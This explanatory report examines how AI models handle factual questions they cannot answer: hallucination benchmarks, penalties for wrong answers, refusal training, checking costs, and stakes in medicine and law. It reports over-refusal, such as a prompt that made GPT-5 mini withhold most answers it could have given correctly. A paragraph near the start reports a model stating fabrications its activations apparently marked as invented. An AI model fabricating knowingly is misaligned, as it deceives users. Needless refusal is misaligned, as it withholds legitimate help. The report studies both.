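Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the public part of AA-Omniscience, which covers 41 topics. Its net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.57. That was slightly below Mythos 5, though within the margin of error, and above all other Claude models. Mythos 5.1 refused less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones. Since the net scores were nearly equal, the two increases must have been about the same size. The change is therefore neutral if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, and harmful if it does more.

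According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, but it answered more often when uncertain and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. A newer model may therefore know more but be worse at declining questions it can't answer.

Anthropic briefly describes post-training and fine-tuning meant to align the model's behaviour with a published statement of values, but does not explain how training treats questions whose answers the model does not know. The tests have also varied between cards. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists three tests of factual knowledge. One was an internal set of difficult questions, on which the model got 60.1% right and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27.0%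 wrong. The factual hallucinations section of the Mythos 5.1 card covers only AA-Omniscience.

"Hallucination" also refers to different behaviours within the same document. In simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool results and users' earlier messages significantly less than previous models did. Those are intrinsic errors, whereas the extra wrong answers on AA-Omniscience are extrinsic, so a model can improve on one kind and get worse on the other.

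Anthropic's study of Mythos 5.1's internal activations is more suggestive. The researchers used a tool that translates activations into written descriptions, and an investigating model looked for places where these descriptions differed from what Mythos 5.1 wrote. In some cases Mythos 5.1 made something up while its activations appeared to represent the content as fabricated. In others it left out a caveat that it seemed to represent as important. The transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model and had already raised suspicion, so they don't show how common this is. The cases fit the earlier finding that a model may have an internal signal of its own ignorance without using it.

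### Google and a very low rate

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, describe Google's cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, with 1,000 questions. Their main score is F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision. If A is accuracy and a is the answer rate, it simplifies to

F1 = 2A / (1 + a)

Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 55.6, the highest of the models tested. Google DeepMind (2025) reports an accuracy of 54.5% for it on the same test. If both figures describe similar runs, the model answered 96% of the questions (2 × 54.5/55.6 − 1) and refused only about 4%.

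F1 encourages guessing, because one more answer raises the score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1, or about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's later comparison uses plain accuracy, which encourages guessing however low the odds of being right. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1%, but that figure doesn't show how many of the remaining questions it refused to answer.

Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026, has very different results. Artificial Analysis gives it a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest of any model listed, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude models have the three highest accuracy scores, between 66% and 68%, so Argon answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to only 4% of the remaining 34% or more, so it must have declined or only partly answered about a third of the test or more.

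No other result from a commercial model comes closer to the behaviour that refusal training is meant to produce. This result doesn't show which method was used, since refusal tuning, a reward that penalises errors or a confidence threshold could all produce it. The share of refused questions that Argon could have answered also matters, but the hallucination rate doesn't measure it.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives overviews of how Google designed and evaluated its models. But Werth, in *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*, criticised the company for withholding these rates and contrasted it with Anthropic and OpenAI.

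### What the 2026 figures leave out

OpenAI's hallucination section for GPT-6 Astra covers refusal in less detail than the one for GPT-5. It drops SimpleQA and uses only ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measures whether the new response contains any factual error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially when it had little time to reason.

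These conversations reflect real use better than a trivia test does, but users can flag only the mistakes they notice, and a plausible false birthday is easy to miss. The choice of conversations may also favour Astra, because some may have been selected for errors that Sol made. A response that admits ignorance contains no error, so it counts the same as a correct answer, and OpenAI does not report how often Astra declined to answer.

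Neither company covers calibration in its section on hallucination, although Anthropic's researchers measured it in detail in 2022. Without calibration figures, a business using one of these models can't tell how often answers given with 80% confidence are correct.

Neither company reports how often its models decline factual questions they could have answered correctly. Both test whether their models decline harmless requests, but those tests cover refusals made for safety reasons. A two-pass test would measure the rate for factual questions by asking the model the refused questions again and requiring an answer.

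## What stands in the way of wider use?

Few models refuse often. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) told 36 models to answer only if they were confident. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and every other model attempted at least 65%. Possible explanations are that tests reward guessing, users dislike refusals, the methods cost too much, real answers contain too many claims for a single decision to answer or refuse, and web search makes refusal less necessary.

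### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues mostly blame benchmarks that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. They prove that refusing to answer is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. If two models know the same facts but only one guesses when unsure, that model will score higher on average.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine mark each response right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The nine include MMLU-Pro (academic questions), GPQA (science) and SWE-bench (software repair). Three of them use language models as graders, which sometimes accept a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each response from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response containing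 a hallucination.

The survey measures how a small sample of ten tests award points. The claim that these scoring rules shape the training of commercial models is an inference. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, a reward that treated refusals like errors almost eliminated refusals, which supports part of that inference. But companies disclose too little about their rewards for outsiders to check how closely those rewards follow the benchmarks.

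Kalai and colleagues' paper has four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, and it places much of the responsibility on public tests. A company can still choose to reward refusals, whatever the leaderboards measure. One author acknowledged this in a talk about the paper, saying that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored slightly lower than o4-mini on plain accuracy in SimpleQA.

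Another reply, in The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, is that the idea isn't new. Kalai and colleagues agree that others had already noticed the problem with right-or-wrong scoring. They object to the usual remedy of building a separate hallucination test. They argue that a few such tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing, and they cite the 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which noted that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to become widely used.

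### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the established benchmarks instead. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. Answering would then raise the model's expected score only if its chance of being right were above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for 0.9. (For 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

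Stating the threshold matters because testers will disagree about how harmful an error is. If the penalty for errors is hidden, a model that often declines to answer scores best under one tester's choice of penalty, and a model that rarely declines scores best under another's. A single model could do well under both if the penalty were included in the question, because it could adjust how readily it answers.

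Early evidence suggested that models couldn't learn to adjust to different confidence thresholds. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) describe a model that was trained on randomly chosen thresholds but behaved almost identically at all of them. They attribute the failure to the effect seen in KARL, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation and so cancels the size of the reward. If four of eight responses are correct and four are wrong, the correct ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9.

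Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group's mean reward but leaves out the division. In the same example, the advantages become ±1 for a penalty of 1 and ±5 for a penalty of 9. This preserves the difference between thresholds but lets the high thresholds dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ, which leaves the threshold unchanged. During training, b rises from 0 to 1, so by the end a correct answer earns exactly one point more than a wrong one at every threshold.

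He et al. trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 30,000 mathematics and factual questions, then tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average refusal rate rose from about 19% to 49% and average precision from about 68% to 81%. A rough estimate from these averages is that the model gave about 14 fewer correct answers and 16 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Refusing at random would have lost about 34 correct answers to avoid those 16 wrong ones.

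A single model can respond to different stated penalties, but it doesn't yet reliably reach the precision a user asks for. A user who asked for at least 90% would have got 81% on average.

### A leaderboard that subtracts errors

AA-Omniscience adds a penalty for wrong answers to a widely followed ranking. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and science. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy for leading models.

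In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A program that refused every question would have come fourth.

The latest results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026. The table compares two leading models from each version. The figures for wrong answers, refusals and Gemini's accuracy are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores and rates.

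| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Refused or partly correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

The best score rose from 4.8 on the old version to 54 on the new one. The two versions aren't directly comparable, because the new one has 3,000 questions, some of them new or corrected. But an easier test is unlikely to explain the rise, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new version.

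Ranking the listed models by accuracy alone would put Claude Fable 5.1 first and hide the advantage of Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest net score. Carbon gives about nine fewer correct answers per 100 questions but 17 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.54 times the benefit of a correct one.

Gemini 4 Argon has a 4% hallucination rate but is not among the top three by net score. Its net score is therefore at most 46, so it answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly. Either it knows less than Carbon or it refuses more questions that it could answer.

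General rankings have also begun to penalise errors. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro and two other tests from its Intelligence Index, a combined measure of ability, and added AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists AA-Omniscience among its measures of factuality.

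The change is still limited. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. Another 10% goes to HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions that prompts models for a confidence score but ranks them by correct answers.

The formula can also lower a model's index when the model replaces a refusal with a correct answer, because it divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct. If a model with 68 correct answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 refusals makes one such replacement, it gains 0.10 points for accuracy but loses 0.11 points because its hallucination rate rises from 22/32 to 22/31. A developer trying to raise this model's index would therefore gain nothing by getting it to answer a question it had needlessly refused.

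### Would people accept more refusals?

The evidence that people prefer confident answers is mostly indirect. Xu and colleagues' reward model, trained only on general preferences for helpfulness, usually scored wrong answers above refusals on GSM8K word problems but not on arithmetic. The model was small and dates from 2024, and its scores reflect one set of preference data rather than how people react when an assistant declines to answer.

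Annotators may not notice that an answer is false, so their choices can't show what they would prefer if they knew which answers were wrong.

If an assistant often refuses to answer, its users may move to a competitor that always does. This commercial argument is an inference, and its strength depends on how often refusals occur and whether they are justified. A simple approach can make refusals very common. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models to respond "I don't know" when uncertain and tested them on PopQA, a set of factual questions about mostly obscure subjects. GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

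Zong and colleagues then required a best guess for each refused question, as in the two-pass test. They found that the simple instruction had made GPT-5 mini withhold 53% of the answers it could have got right. People would have good reason to stop using an assistant that withholds so many correct answers.

Their own prompt does better. It asks for a confidence score, lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and states payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". These payoffs imply a confidence threshold of 0.7 for answering. The table gives GPT-5 mini's results per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates. For the last row, the researchers kept only the answers with the highest stated confidence and chose the cutoff to match I-CALM's answer rate.

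| Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Cutoff on stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 |

I-CALM loses about 0.28 correct answers for each error it avoids, compared with 0.50 for the simple instruction. The cutoff does slightly better than I-CALM on this model, but I-CALM's refusals were better targeted on average across the three models tested. These results weaken the commercial argument against refusals in general, since a better prompt can keep many of the correct answers that a crude one loses.

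Refusal rates on these tests also overstate what users would see, because PopQA and AA-Omniscience consist largely of questions that are hard for models. If such questions made up one in 20 of a person's requests and the assistant refused 40% of them, those refusals would affect 2% of all requests. A specialist who asks mostly obscure questions would see many more refusals.

Errors can drive customers away too. The Algorithmic Bridge argues that failure rates are still far too high for companies to build AI into serious work. That is a commentator's opinion, but a business that has to check every answer may prefer an assistant that marks the ones it is unsure of.

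### What it costs to check one answer

Some methods add almost no computation to an answer, while others multiply the amount needed. The rough comparison in the table assumes 20 tokens each for a short answer, an extracted answer or a reworded question, and 500 for step-by-step reasoning, which is close to the average in Arana and colleagues' repair experiment. It counts only the text the models write, not the computation needed to read prompts and run small classifiers.

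| Method | Tokens for one question | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 20 | 1 |
| Refusal tuning or RLKF | 20 | 1 |
| C3, first label "unsure" | 20 | 1 |
| C3, first label "confident" | 20 + 200 + 80 = 300 | 3 |
| Agreement among five samples | 100 + 100 = 200 | 2 |
| Ten rewordings | 200 + 200 = 400 | 2 |
| EKBM, "sure" | 20 | 1 |
| EKBM, "unsure" | 20 + 500 = 520 | 2 |

C3's 300 tokens cover the original answer, a list of ten possible answers and four multiple-choice responses. The row for agreement includes a separate call to extract each answer, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment. R-Tuning's main form adds a few tokens to state confidence.

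The average number of tokens depends on how often the extra steps are needed. Llama 2 7B's first label was "confident" on 21.6% of Natural Questions, so C3 would average about 80 tokens if it skipped the rest. EKBM sent 27.7% of its MultiWOZ predictions for refinement, so it would average about 160. Nobody has tested EKBM on factual questions, so its rows only illustrate how many tokens it takes to hand over an answer.

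At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a million ordinary answers would cost $200, and checking each with ten rewordings would raise that to about $4,000. The difference matters to a free service with many users but may be negligible for a medical or legal one. Repeated sampling is much more expensive with models that reason before answering. If each response takes 5,000 tokens, five samples take 25,000. Running the samples in parallel limits the delay but doesn't reduce the computation.

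Refusal tuning and RLKF move the cost into training. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 questions, which comes to 1.6 million tokens, or $16 at the same price. The labels are therefore cheap where an answer key exists. Retraining and retesting the model whenever the labels go out of date costs more.

Developers also can't safely reuse one model's labels for another, as KBM's poor results with Llama3-70B showed. KARL partly avoids this problem by calculating its labels during training.

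A fixed penalty adds to the cost because a developer generally has to retrain the model or choose another one when the harm from errors changes, as He and colleagues point out. With RLEC, the developer only has to change a number in the prompt. I-CALM requires no training and works in a single response. Cost is therefore a serious obstacle to repeated checking, but a weak explanation for why developers don't use any of these methods.

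### Answers that are partly known

Kalai and colleagues use a request for a biography as an example of a prompt whose answer contains many claims. Their framework counts a response as an error if it contains even one falsehood, though they note that it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods.

Suppose a biography contains ten independent claims. The model is 95% likely to be right about each of six of them and 30% likely to be right about each of the other four.

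| Response | True claims expected | False claims expected |
|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| The six likely claims | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Refuse entirely | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out the four doubtful claims loses 0.43 true claims for each false one avoided, while refusing the whole request loses 2.2. But at a threshold of 0.75, a reward that marks the whole response wrong for one error would favour refusal even over the six-claim version, because the chance that all six claims are true is only 74%. Although this argument rests on arithmetic, it shows a real mismatch between the usual training reward and what a reader wants.

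*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes avoiding this mismatch by training a model to state its confidence in individual claims. The researchers combined these figures into one score for the whole response, which separated correct from incorrect responses about as well as a confidence score given directly for the response.

The link between confidence and accuracy has been illustrated with BeyondAIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems. An early mistake in a solution usually makes the final answer wrong, but one wrong date in a biography doesn't affect the other facts. A good score for the whole solution therefore doesn't prove that a model can pick out the one doubtful claim in a biography.

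A model can also know part of a single fact. For example, it might correctly say that Adam Kalai's birthday is in autumn without knowing the day. Kalai and colleagues list hedging, leaving out details and asking the user a question as alternatives to "I don't know". They also warn that stating confidence as a number can sound unnatural, as when an assistant says it is 1/365 certain of a date.

Scoring gives developers little reason to encourage approximate answers. Jackson and colleagues use a question about the heating value of coal coke. The correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, and they class "25" as partly correct, which neither raises nor lowers the net score. It therefore counts the same as a refusal, although a reader might find it much more useful.

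### What web search leaves unsolved

When an answer is easy to find, searching for it is better than refusing to answer. In the 2024 experiments with KBM, always searching greatly raised Qwen2-7B's average score, but the score was still about a fifth below the maximum.

More recent evidence from consumer products is harder to interpret. According to Voronoi, a data-visualisation site, the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it tested. Misrepresenting an article is different from lacking a fact, and finding more articles wouldn't necessarily correct it.

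The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) discusses an independent test of Google's AI search summaries. The test used only questions that had one indisputable, unchanging answer and had caused GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to hallucinate. Google objected that these questions did not represent ordinary searches, and Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the objection "somewhat valid". An error rate on such questions can't be applied to everyday use. Sap also noted that researchers have to test these products through the normal user interface, because most lack a more controlled way to submit questions.

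Kalai and colleagues' result about scoring also applies to models with search. If a search finds nothing useful and the test gives no credit for refusing, guessing still scores higher on average. Search also may not help with intrinsic errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

A model also has to recognise a gap in its knowledge before it searches. Jackson and colleagues argue that a badly calibrated model will run unnecessary searches and skip necessary ones, and that a model with little stored knowledge may misunderstand an acronym and search for the wrong thing. They suggest that a model such as Claude 4.5 Haiku could work well with search tools. It answered only 16% of their questions correctly, but gave a wrong answer in just 26% of the remaining cases. Their benchmark doesn't allow searches, so they inferred this from how the model behaves without them.

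Like any gain in accuracy, effective search also makes it harder to choose which questions a model should still refuse, because wrong answers become rarer. If search raises correct answers from 60 to 90 per 100 questions, a model that refuses at random loses nine correct answers for every error it avoids, up from 1.5.

### Medicine and law

The case for refusing is stronger where errors do more harm. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, cites two documented examples. OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper fabricated misleading text in transcripts of medical conversations, and Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer. These examples show harm from wrong output but don't test whether a system that refused would have done better. Because Whisper transcribes recordings, its equivalent of refusing would be to mark a passage as unclear.

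The right confidence threshold for answering can vary even within one profession. Zong and colleagues describe an injured person who asks how long they have to file a legal claim. If missing the deadline would do 20 times as much harm as a correct answer would do good, the break-even rule gives a threshold of 20/21, or about 95%. But they also suggest that a friend who had recently filed in the same court might reasonably answer if the deadline were close and the person couldn't afford a lawyer, since refusing does more harm when nobody else is available to ask.

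Some professional benchmarks now treat false statements more severely. Artificial Analysis runs a version, with 120 private tasks, of the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company. A document that meets every other requirement still scores zero if it contains a material hallucination. This discourages a model from adding doubtful claims that the task doesn't require. But if the task requires a fact the model can't establish, leaving it out may also fail the task, so the model has little to lose by guessing.

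MLCR-AA, a medical benchmark in the same collection, has a similar problem. It tests whether models can answer questions from long patient records, and an answer passes only if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record. An answer that leaves out a doubtful finding can therefore fail just like one that invents a finding, although a doctor could follow up the omission more safely.
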